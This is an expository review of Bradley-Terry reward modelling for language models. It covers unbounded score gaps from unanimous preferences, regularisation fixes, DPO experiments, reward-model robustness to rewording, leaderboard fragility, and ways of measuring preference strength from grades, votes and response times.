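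*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition in terms of a graph in which each vote is an arrow from the winner to the loser. The scores are finite if you can follow the arrows from any response to any other. For example, if all 100 annotators pick A over C, but one person picks C over B and another picks B over A, the arrows lead from A to C to B and back to A. A's lead over C is then finite even though the vote between them was unanimous.

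Suppose everyone picks A over C, everyone picks B over C, and nobody compares A with B. Butler and Whelan classify the fitted probability of choosing A over B as arbitrary, since every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. This is the extreme case of the amplification problem, because A and B each lead C by an infinite gap and the difference between two infinite gaps can be anything.

Strong preferences make this much more likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that every compared pair receives at least one vote each way, which is enough for finite scores if the comparisons link all the responses. For three responses, the bound reaches 95% after 10 votes per pair if the most lopsided choice probability is 0.6, and after 477 if it is 0.99. Scores can also be finite when some pairs have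 votes in only one direction, as the chain from C back to A shows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives a condition for any pattern of comparisons, based on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which reflects how well the votes determine the least certain combination of scores.

Preference datasets for language models fall far short of these numbers. HelpSteer2 has about one usable comparison per prompt, so if every response had its own freely adjustable score, almost every gap between scores in the fitted model would be infinite.

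### How training widens the gaps

A reward model computes its scores from shared weights. The scores can grow without limit if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling these weights keeps every ranking correct and lowers the loss on every pair.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models, gradient descent widens every gap without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to the smallest gaps, enough to raise a prediction from 0.99 to 0.999. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), late in training the weights mostly grow, while their direction slowly turns towards the one that separates the examples most widely.

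This growth is often harmless for an ordinary classifier, because only the direction of the weights determines which option it picks. Soudry and colleagues use the growth to explain why long training can keep improving a classifier's choices while its loss on new data rises. In RLHF, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the policy is trained on the scores. When the labels are unanimous, that size depends on when the developer stopped training.

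### Grades do not set a ceiling

Asking annotators how much better a response is might solve the problem, since "slightly better" suggests a limited gap. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Binary Preferences* with a model that learns thresholds on the score gap to separate the grades. If the thresholds are at 1 and 2, for example, a gap of 1.5 falls in the grade between them. The model uses the logistic curve to calculate each grade's probability, so nearby grades remain possible.

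Their Theorem 3.1 shows that grades alone don't keep the scores finite. The grades fix the gaps between scores relative to one another but not their overall size. Suppose the model places every training pair between the right thresholds. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 keeps every pair in its place and lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows. In the example, the model gives the middle grade a probability of 0.24. Multiplying everything by ten makes the gap 15 and the thresholds 10 and 20, which raises the probability to 0.99.

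Afsharrad and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squared thresholds. In a training run on HelpSteer3, the thresholds kept growing throughout without the penalty but settled with it. They conclude that the penalty guarantees a finite solution, but their formula leaves an exception. The penalty limits the gap for weaker grades, but the top grade has no threshold above it, so a wider gap always makes that grade more likely. If annotators always give a pair the top grade, nothing in the loss for that pair limits its gap.

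Using graded preferences still seems to help in practice. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a standard Bradley-Terry model and their graded model on HelpSteer2 and tested both on the benchmark RewardBench. The standard model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 3.8 and a maximum of about 20. A gap of 20 means odds of nearly 500 million to one, which no preference dataset could justify. The graded model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 and a maximum of 2.5. The drop in errors is the clearer improvement, because the comparison doesn't adjust for scale and the smaller gaps may partly reflect a smaller scale for all the scores.

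### What keeps scores finite in practice

Sharing weights across prompts partly limits the reward gaps that unanimous labels can produce. If annotators prefer shorter responses on some prompts and longer ones on others, the conflicting labels limit the weight the model gives to brevity, much as dissenting votes limit the gap for a single pair. The labels don't limit the weight of a feature that always loses, such as a spreadsheet error. A large network may also be able to memorise the exceptions, in which case even conflicting labels no longer limit the gaps.

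Stopping training early helps more. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain why in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, using three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The first should beat the third 73% of the time, so the single vote has a 27% chance of going the wrong way. If it does, a fully trained model would score the third response infinitely higher than the first. The true preference is weak, and the labels are unanimous only because there is one vote.

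After a single training step from equal scores, by contrast, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference would be about 461 for the first response and 1 for the third, so the first would still rank highest. This is one reason the usual single pass through the data works well.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to train for longer without overfitting. After each pass over the data, their method moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction, so a label of 1 becomes a soft label. Scores for frequently compared pairs adjust before their labels change much, while labels for rare pairs drift towards 0.5 before their scores can grow. They tested the method on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using labels generated by a larger reward model. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss on new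 data kept falling with their method.

Their analysis also says that the method has a single resting point, where the gap is zero and the label is 0.5. That is true only for pairs with some dissent. Solving their equations for a unanimous pair gives a different result, which isn't in the paper. The gap d settles where

n(1 − p) = λd

Here n is the number of votes, p is the model's probability for the winner and λ is the speed of the label updates divided by the speed of the score updates. Adding a penalty of λd²/2 to the pair's loss gives exactly the same gap. With λ = 1, the gap is 0.4 after one vote, 3.4 after 100 unanimous votes and 5.2 after 1,000. The votes rule out small gaps, but the developer's choice of λ determines how large the gap becomes. After 100 unanimous votes, the gap is 5.2 with λ = 0.1 and 7.2 with λ = 0.01.

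In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at where the growth happens inside the network. The weights of the final layer, which turns the internal state into a score, stayed close to their starting size during training. Instead, the internal states of the preferred and rejected responses moved further apart within a single pass through the data. Limiting training to one pass therefore slows the growth but doesn't prevent it.

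They proposed a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which squares the average score of all the responses in a training batch. As written, the penalty doesn't directly limit the gaps between scores, because scores of 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty, just like scores of 1 and −1. The gradient printed in the paper would pull each large score towards zero separately, but it doesn't follow from that formula. The penalty nevertheless made the internal states vary less in size. It also improved agreement with the reference model that supplied the labels, including on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models.

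Hong and colleagues also changed the loss. A loss that pushed the scores further apart did consistently worse than standard training. One that stopped rewarding gaps beyond a fixed size sometimes did better on responses from unfamiliar models. Dividing out the size of the scores did worse in every test. These results suggest that the size of a gap carries useful information, even though standard training exaggerates the gap.

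On the benchmark RM-Bench, the strongest version of the penalty raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%.

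## Do trained models show this sensitivity?

To test whether language models behave as the formulas predict, Xu and Kankanhalli trained some to prefer certain animals to others. In one version, dogs won 99% of the training comparisons between dogs and cats. The share that cats won against birds varied across datasets from 0 to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. No training example compared dogs with birds, so the model's preference between those two had to come from what it learned about the other pairs.

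For this design, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the probability of choosing dogs over birds is 0 if cats never beat birds, 84% if cats win 5% of the time, 92% if they win 10% and 99% if they win 50%. Most of the change should therefore come in the first of the twenty steps.

### The animal experiment

Each training example contained a question that offered two animals, a chosen answer that favoured one of them and a rejected answer that favoured the other. Xu and Kankanhalli generated the examples from 20 question templates and 30 answer templates. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on each dataset for one pass with DPO. Because the model might already choose dogs more often than birds, they repeated the experiment with the animals in all six possible orders. They used three random seeds per dataset, for 378 runs. They asked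 each trained model 200 times which of two animals it preferred, and took the share of answers favouring each animal as the learned probability.

The learned preference between the two animals that were never compared in training changed from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Models with similar cat–bird preferences could also differ greatly in their dog–bird preferences, and vice versa. A second language model, zephyr-7b-alpha, behaved similarly.

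As a control, Xu and Kankanhalli repeated the Llama runs with dogs and cats evenly matched. According to their poster, the dog–bird preference now tended to rise in proportion to the cat–bird preference. The formula predicts this too, because if people are evenly split between dogs and cats, both animals should do equally well against birds.

The results matched the theory only partly, because some of the large shifts happened outside the ranges where it predicts amplification. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that optimisation difficulties and the language models' existing biases may be responsible, and leave the question to future work.

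### What the experiment can and cannot show

In the theory, all three responses answer the same prompt, so each has one score and the gaps between them must add up. In the experiment, each pair of animals has its own question, and the DPO loss does not force a model's answer to "dog or bird?" to agree with its answers to "dog or cat?" and "cat or bird?". The results show that a trained language model still carries preferences over from one question to another roughly as adding score gaps would predict, which the algebra alone could not establish. This carry-over need not be exact, which may be one reason some shifts appeared in unexpected places.

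The measurement may be another reason. The implicit score in DPO includes a constant multiplier, β, which Xu and Kankanhalli set to 0.1. A 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and with this β the log-odds between the two answers have to change by 46 to produce that gap. A model that fitted the data perfectly would choose dogs over cats practically every time, rather than 99% of the time.

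The same factor of ten exaggerates weak preferences. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between cats and birds. The ideal DPO model chooses cats in 12% of its answers if cats win 45% of the training comparisons, and in 88% if they win 55%. This is a new calculation, and one pass of training may stop well short of the ideal, but it shows that answers can shift this much without any strong preference in the data. A large shift therefore isn't by itself a sign of the amplification in the theory. The control is more informative because β was the same whether dogs won 99% or 50% of their comparisons with cats, so the difference between those two sets of runs must come from the strong preference.

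Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that a DPO model can score answers accurately without being able to produce correct ones. They trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model gave the correct route a higher implicit score in 99.3% of test pairs, but it could not produce a single correct route.

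They also found that implicit scores depend more on a response's exact wording than an ordinary reward model's scores do. When training raises the implicit score of one response, the score of another with the same meaning but different words may stay the same or fall. An ordinary reward model scores a response from the network's internal state, which captures more of the meaning. The animal experiment tested only DPO models, so the effects may differ in size for a separate reward model.

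The experiment also didn't introduce the kind of small error that motivates the theory, because the dog–cat share stayed at exactly 99% in the main runs while the cat–bird share varied over its whole range. A more direct test would fix the cat–bird share at 2% and compare models trained with dogs beating cats 98% and 99% of the time. According to the formula, the dog–bird preference should be 50% and 67%, respectively. Two hundred answers are enough to detect that difference, but too few to tell a learned preference of 98% from one of 99%.

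According to the theory, models trained on the same data could disagree about an unseen pair, so comparing random seeds is another direct test. Xu and Kankanhalli plot the spread across their three seeds as shaded bands. If strong preferences amplify differences between training runs, the dog–bird bands should be wider relative to the other pairs' bands when dogs are preferred to cats 99% of the time than when the two are equally preferred. Three seeds are few for this comparison.

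### How often do reward models make extreme predictions?

The amplification matters in practice only if reward models often predict probabilities near 0 or 1. Xu and Kankanhalli checked two public models on the test split of hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic. The test split contains 8,552 pairs of responses, each labeled with the one an annotator chose. The models were NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and a much smaller OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa language model. The table shows how many pairs fell into each range of predicted probability for the annotator's choice.

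| Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Nemotron | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,184 | 22 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 363 | 62 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 3,636 | 7,037 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1,574 | 1,264 |
| 0.99 or above | 1,795 | 167 |

Nemotron gave the annotator's choice a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, and the DeBERTa model did so in 2%. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that strong preferences are not uncommon in real datasets. But both models scored the same pairs with the same labels, so the dataset can't explain the tenfold difference, which partly reflects how widely each model spreads its scores.

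They explain the effect of that spread with a simple statistical model. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and the two scores in a pair are independent. The gap between them is then normal with variance 2σ². The logistic function converts this gap into a probability, which therefore follows a logit-normal distribution. When the scores have a standard deviation of 1, about 0.1% of pairs have a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. The share rises to 10% with a standard deviation of 2 and to 28% with 3.

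If each model's score gaps are normally distributed around zero, the middle row of the table implies a standard deviation of roughly 3.9 for Nemotron and 1.6 for the DeBERTa model. Dividing all of Nemotron's scores by 2.4 would make the two standard deviations nearly equal without changing which response in each pair scores higher.

The counts also let us check whether the extreme predictions are overconfident. Nemotron gave one of the two responses a probability of at least 0.90 in 4,916 pairs, and the annotator preferred that response in 3,369 of them (69%). For the DeBERTa model, the figure was 1,431 of 1,515 such pairs (94%). If the predicted probabilities matched the share of annotators who prefer each response, both percentages should be at least 90%. Nemotron may have learned from people with different standards, and the DeBERTa model may suit this dataset better. Still, many of Nemotron's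 near-certain predictions clearly don't correspond to near-unanimous preferences among the people who labelled these pairs.

### A refusal that loses to a harmful answer

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for a case in which the sensitivity would make a reward model prefer a bad response to a good one. They used an hh-rlhf prompt in which a user asks which poison would make someone ill without killing them. The annotator had chosen the response "Why do you want to know this?" over a long reply that offered suggestions. Xu and Kankanhalli wrote a second version of the refusal, which added "I'm not sure I want to tell you," and a short version of the harmful reply. They then scored all four responses with Nemotron.

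The table gives the probabilities they report, along with the score gaps those probabilities imply.

| The refusal compared with | Probability, original wording | Probability, new wording | Score gap, original wording | Score gap, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long harmful reply | 0.9993 | 0.9820 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| The short harmful reply | 0.9526 | 0.4378 | 3.0 | −0.25 |

With the new wording, the probability that the model prefers the refusal falls by less than two percentage points against the long reply but by 51 points against the short one, so the model now prefers the short, harmful reply. Xu and Kankanhalli present this as an example of a small change in a strong preference causing a large change elsewhere.

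However, the rewording lowered the refusal's score relative to the other response by about 3.3 points in both comparisons. The two drops must be equal, apart from rounding, because the reward model scores each response separately and only the refusal changed. The change looks small against the long reply only because a large change in score barely moves a probability that is already near 1. The odds in that comparison still fell from about 1,400 to 1 to about 55 to 1.

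The strong preference for the refusal over the long reply therefore didn't cause the reversal. Without the long reply, Nemotron would still have scored the reworded refusal below the short harmful reply. The fault is that adding one sentence to the refusal, which still declines to help, lowered its score by 3.3 points. Xu and Kankanhalli leave the reason for that drop outside the scope of their paper. Strong preferences in the training data might have contributed by stretching the whole score scale, but we can't tell from this example whether they did.

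It does show how a developer could miss the problem. Someone who compared each refusal only with the long reply would see the model prefer both refusals almost every time, and might reasonably conclude that the wording made no difference. Checking the raw scores would reveal the drop.

Xu and Kankanhalli also built the example deliberately. They rewrote a good response until its probability fell to about 0.98, then wrote a bad response with a score in the right range. The example proves that such reversals exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

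### Rewording tests on a larger scale

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence of how common this sensitivity is, because they did not design their edits around any one model's weaknesses. They tested ten leading reward models. In one test, a language model paraphrased the prompt and both responses. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and from 88% to 80% for InternLM2-20B-Reward. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which could explain part of the drop.

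Deleting one word from the prompt and one from each response usually lowered accuracy by zero to four points. The largest drops came from edits that added misleading cues. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the incorrect code, one three-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%.

Wu and colleagues also found that some edits changed the raw scores drastically while barely affecting accuracy. The reworded refusal follows the same pattern. A response that leads by seven points can lose three and still be ranked correctly. They therefore regard the drop in accuracy as a lower bound on the damage, since unstable scores could also disrupt policy training.

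These results don't show that strong preferences cause the fragility, and the generative models suggest that they are at most part of the explanation. Three of the ten models were generative, meaning that they read both responses together and name the better one instead of scoring each separately. They were about as fragile as the others. One of the two largest, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, fell from 92% to 82% on paraphrases. A model can therefore be fragile to rewording even if it doesn't use separate scores joined by the Bradley-Terry formula.

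Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models on numerical ratings in HelpSteer2, using the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating as the loss. This loss gives every score a finite target, so unanimous labels can't push the scores apart without limit. The standard version of these models still lost 15 points of accuracy on chat prompts across all the edits.

The version trained to give paraphrases similar scores lost about half as much accuracy, and was also more robust to edits very unlike paraphrases. On safety prompts the drop shrank from 9 points to 6, but accuracy on the edited prompts was slightly lower than without this training, because the model had become less accurate overall. This kind of training directly targets the fault in the refusal example, since it discourages large score changes between equivalent wordings without requiring developers to weaken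 any strong preference.

### Two votes that change a leaderboard

Another way to test sensitivity is to remove some of the votes instead of rewording the responses. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the language models by the scores they get from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes.

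Checking every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so they first estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the result. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

In both votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. In one, a user asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred Vicuna-13b's unfinished answer. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it picked GPT-4's answer each time as the one a typical user would prefer. Whether such votes reflect mistakes or unusual tastes, they shift the models' estimated scores more than expected results do, just as a chess master's rating changes more after a loss to a beginner than after a win.

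The upsets account for only part of the fragility. Surprising votes push the scores harder, so a loss to which the model gave a 5% probability pushes with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. If the votes were otherwise equally influential, changing the leader would have taken about four losses in even matches instead of two upsets, which is still a tiny share of the 57,477 votes.

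The narrow gap between the leaders matters much more. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove another 38 votes to change the leader. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove another 63. They found the same kind of fragility in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Some other ranking changes involved no lopsided match. For example, removing one vote between Gemini Pro and Mixtral, which ranked tenth and eleventh, swapped them. These results fit the theory of Xu and Kankanhalli, in which a strong preference amplifies errors only if the model uses it to infer a preference much closer to even.

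Random removals had far less effect than these targeted ones. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed on top in 97% of trials. On the other eight datasets they tested, removing a random 1% never changed the top model.

A leaderboard also differs from a reward model in ways that could make it more or less stable. A leaderboard estimates each language model's score from thousands of votes, whereas a reward model often has only one vote on a pair of responses and must otherwise rely on votes on similar pairs. Relying on similar pairs could dilute the effect of one odd vote or spread it to many other predictions. Testing this would require retraining a reward model without the suspect votes, which takes far more compute than refitting a few dozen scores.

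## How reliably can the strength of a preference be measured?

Training data seldom include the vote shares assumed in the worked examples, so developers who want to treat strong preferences differently must first identify them. Developers can ask annotators how much better one response is than the other, collect several votes on each pair, or record how long annotators take to decide.

### Asking for a grade

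For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses in HelpSteer2. Each annotator first rated both responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose one of seven options and justified the choice in writing. Six options form a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with −1 and 1 meaning slightly better. The seventh is for pairs in which neither response is valid. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look closely at small differences.

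Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 1 when annotators always give the same label and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Large disagreements, such as −3 against 3, count much more than small ones. The raw labels scored 0.489, which they call moderate.

They then kept the three labels closest to one another for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs, and kappa rose to 0.843. They also averaged the three labels, rounded to a whole number, and dropped the 22% of remaining pairs that came out at 0. Kappa reached 0.878.

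The grades clearly carry some information. They correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings, but this is not an independent check because the same annotators gave the grades and the ratings in one sitting. The weakest grade, "slightly better", is the most sensitive to the order of the responses. Annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of that difference comes from "slightly better" labels.

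### How filtering creates strong preferences

The filter leaves only pairs whose retained labels all favor the same response. Labels that favor different responses can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any three labels that include both values average to 0 after rounding.

This changes the choice probabilities that a reward model can learn. Suppose 80% of people would choose the better response in some group of similar pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. If three annotators vote on each pair, all three choose the better response 51.2% of the time and all three choose the worse one 0.8% of the time. The filter deletes every other pair. Among the survivors, the better response wins 98.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 4.2. With three independent votes per pair, the filter triples the gap whatever the original probability, because it cubes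 the odds. (This calculation and the next are new and follow from the published rules.)

Extra annotators weaken this effect but hide dissent in another way. When a pair has five valid labels, at least three favor the same response. Those three differ by at most two points, so the spread rule can't remove the pair. If the labels are −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, the filter keeps the last three and records the second response as "better", although two of the five annotators thought it much worse.

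The high final kappa is weak evidence that annotators agree on strength. If three annotators labelled every pair at random, using all six grades equally often, the filter would delete most pairs, but kappa on the rest would be 0.83 after the spread rule and 0.86 after the zeros were removed. (If the step from −1 to 1 counts as one grade instead of two, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77.) Weighted kappa depends mostly on agreement about which response is better, and the filter guarantees that agreement. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how well people agree.

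### Does a grade mean the same thing everywhere?

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale and nearly the same filter for 40,476 pairs. Its more than 6,400 annotators included specialists in science, code and 13 languages other than English. Kappa after filtering was 0.890, almost the same as in the earlier study.

In HelpSteer2, the most common overall preference score is 0, and stronger scores are steadily rarer. In HelpSteer3, scores in the general, science and code parts have two peaks, near −2 and 2, while those in the multilingual part have a single peak near 0, as in HelpSteer2.

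Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the grades have one peak in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 but two in other parts. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the parts with two peaks and may have trained them to give firmer judgements, while another company handled the multilingual part. Or the multilingual prompts, which come from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. Neither reason is enough, because HelpSteer2 and the code part of HelpSteer3 both used Scale AI's annotators and ShareGPT prompts, but HelpSteer2 has one peak and the code part has two. The kind of task, the annotators' expertise and the models that wrote the responses also differed. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a grade of 2 means the same thing in two datasets, or even in two parts of the same dataset.

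Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stronger grades in HelpSteer3 predict which response another annotator will prefer. They hid one label at a time and looked at cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the better response. The hidden label matched their choice 96.35% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. Khorasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the grades are informative, but not that they are evenly spaced or work as probabilities.

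The perfect scores, however, follow from the filter. If two visible labels average more than 1.5, at least one of them is 2 or 3. A label on the opposite side would be at least three points away from it, so the filter would already have removed that label or the whole pair. The published counts fit this explanation exactly, since 2,467 pairs with three labels each and 118 mismatches would give the 7,165 usable hidden labels that Khorasani and colleagues report. A real test would require the labels from before filtering.

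### Do score gaps follow agreement?

Counting annotators' votes measures the strength of a preference without asking people to rate it, but it requires keeping the pairs on which annotators disagree. Such disagreement is common. In the unfiltered data that Zhang and colleagues studied, annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody felt more than a slight preference. Response length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

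An even vote can mean that the responses are about equally good, or that people want different things. Reward models handle the first case better than the second. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored the two responses an average of 7.3 points apart in MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, and 3.5 points apart in pairs that most annotators called a tie. But when annotators disagree about which response is better, the gap is, as noted earlier, much like the gap for pairs with an agreed winner.

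Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair. Guessing would score 0.5. Nemotron scored 0.40 and their own Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so contested pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps.

To address this, they built a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response instead of one score. If two responses have different means but large variances, the model predicts that many people would reverse the preference. They trained it to reproduce the full spread of annotators' labels, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. On MultiPref, accuracy stayed at 66% while AUROC rose to 0.62, which is a real improvement but still makes the model a weak detector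 of disagreement.

Later work supports this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares models' scores with human ratings on 500 pairs. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation was 0.25 on all the pairs and 0.11 on the 325 most contested. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because average ratings on contested pairs tend to cluster near the middle, which leaves less variation to predict.

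*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) confirms that training on vote shares as soft labels shrinks the score gap between two responses when annotators disagree about them. But a small gap can then mean either that the responses are similar in quality or that opinion is divided. Predicting a variance alongside the score wasn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the two predictions remained strongly correlated. The cases could be distinguished after coarse labels were added as reference points during training.

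### What response time could add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes using response times to learn from fewer comparisons. Its method is based on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. The evidence drifts towards the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference in value is larger.

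*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version with thresholds at ½ and −½. In this version, if two options differ in value by d, the probability of choosing the better one is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, and the average decision time is tanh(d/2)/(2d). The table compares the probability with the decision time.

| Score gap | Choice probability | Average decision time, relative to an even choice |
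|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.29 |

Between the last two rows, the choice probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the average decision time falls by about a third. Response times could therefore distinguish between strong preferences that have nearly equal choice probabilities. Dividing the average choice (counted as 1 or −1) by the average time gives 2d, so this ratio keeps growing in proportion to the gap.

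The model describes only the time spent deciding, but the time an annotation tool records usually includes reading too, and people read at different speeds.

### Using only the order of the signals

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, tries to get around such differences by comparing response times only within one annotator's work. If an annotator took two seconds on one pair and ten on another, the method assumes that the first preference was stronger, but not that it was five times as strong. Other signals, such as grades or vote counts, can replace time.

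The method ranks an annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and places an artificial item, the anchor, at the bottom with a fixed score of 0. It then fits the Plackett-Luce model to this ranking, using the score gap of each comparison as its score. For two comparisons with gaps d₁ and d₂, the first being stronger, the probability of the ranking is

e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)

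Each 1 is the anchor's weight, e⁰. Ranking both comparisons above the anchor pushes their gaps above zero, so the model also learns which response won. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can include data with no strength signal. Like ordinary grades, the ranking sets no upper limit on the gaps, because the loss keeps falling as d₂ and the difference between d₁ and d₂ grow.

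Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation to measure how well a model learns preference strength. It is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps across random pairs of responses, ignoring which response is ahead. A value of 1 means that the predicted sizes increase exactly linearly with the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about them. Calculating it requires the true values, so it works only in simulations.

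In simulations, small networks learned from 50 comparisons made by artificial annotators who responded at different speeds. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the data. When a drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times, the distance correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.56 and accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. The gains were larger when the times were less noisy. When the times were shuffled so that they carried no useful information, ResponseRank did worse than Bradley-Terry.

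Kaufmann and colleagues then trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen annotation per pair to determine which response was preferred. They tested each version on RewardBench 2 with 30 random seeds.

| Signal used to rank the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Annotator agreement | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
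| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Response time did no better than a random order at indicating preference strength. Its correlation with agreement among annotators was −0.05 overall and −0.08 within one annotator's work, where its correlation with text length was 0.47. MultiPref's timer also included the time annotators spent grading and justifying their choices, so response time might still indicate preference strength in a simpler task.

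Using stated strength improved on Bradley-Terry by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). MultiPref has only two grades of strength, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade, so they added no information about strength.

Measuring strength by annotator agreement gave a clear gain of 3 points and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But this method used four annotations per pair where Bradley-Terry used one, so reaching the same score took about 2.8 times as many annotations. The extra annotations don't explain the whole gain, because when Kaufmann and colleagues gave Bradley-Terry the same agreement figures as soft labels, it improved by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The agreement figures also aren't pure vote counts, since a slight preference counts half as much as a clear one.

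### Can labels without strength ever reveal it?

In the simulations, plain comparisons also carried some information about strength. In one version, the artificial annotators always chose the better option, so vote shares did not depend on the size of the gap. Bradley-Terry training still reached a distance correlation of 0.53, because the network had to fit many comparisons with one smooth scoring rule.

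Whitfill and Slocum prove that labels that don't record preference strength can't guarantee the right policy. Their proof uses two policies that differ on two prompts, where each policy is better on one. Two developers may agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' comparisons would be identical, so any algorithm would give both of them the same policy, which would be wrong for one of them.

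Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The annotators reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. Dividing each annotator's prices by the standard deviation of that annotator's prices puts all the annotators on a common scale. The training loss is the squared difference between the price and the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, so the target gap for each pair is finite. The spelling and medical corrections from the first section can then get very different gaps, even though nearly everyone prefers both.

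The study's most direct test compared two policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which policy they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, training on prices gave an acceptable answer 92% of the time and DPO 33%, counting ties as acceptable for both.

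Other evidence in the paper is weaker. The model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than the DPO model, but part of that difference may come from scale, since DPO training doesn't tie the model's gaps to prices. Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of the same pair and makes no assumption about how gaps vary from one pair to another. Whitfill and Slocum's finding that prices across all pairs are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution therefore doesn't show that Bradley-Terry is wrong, although they argue that it does.

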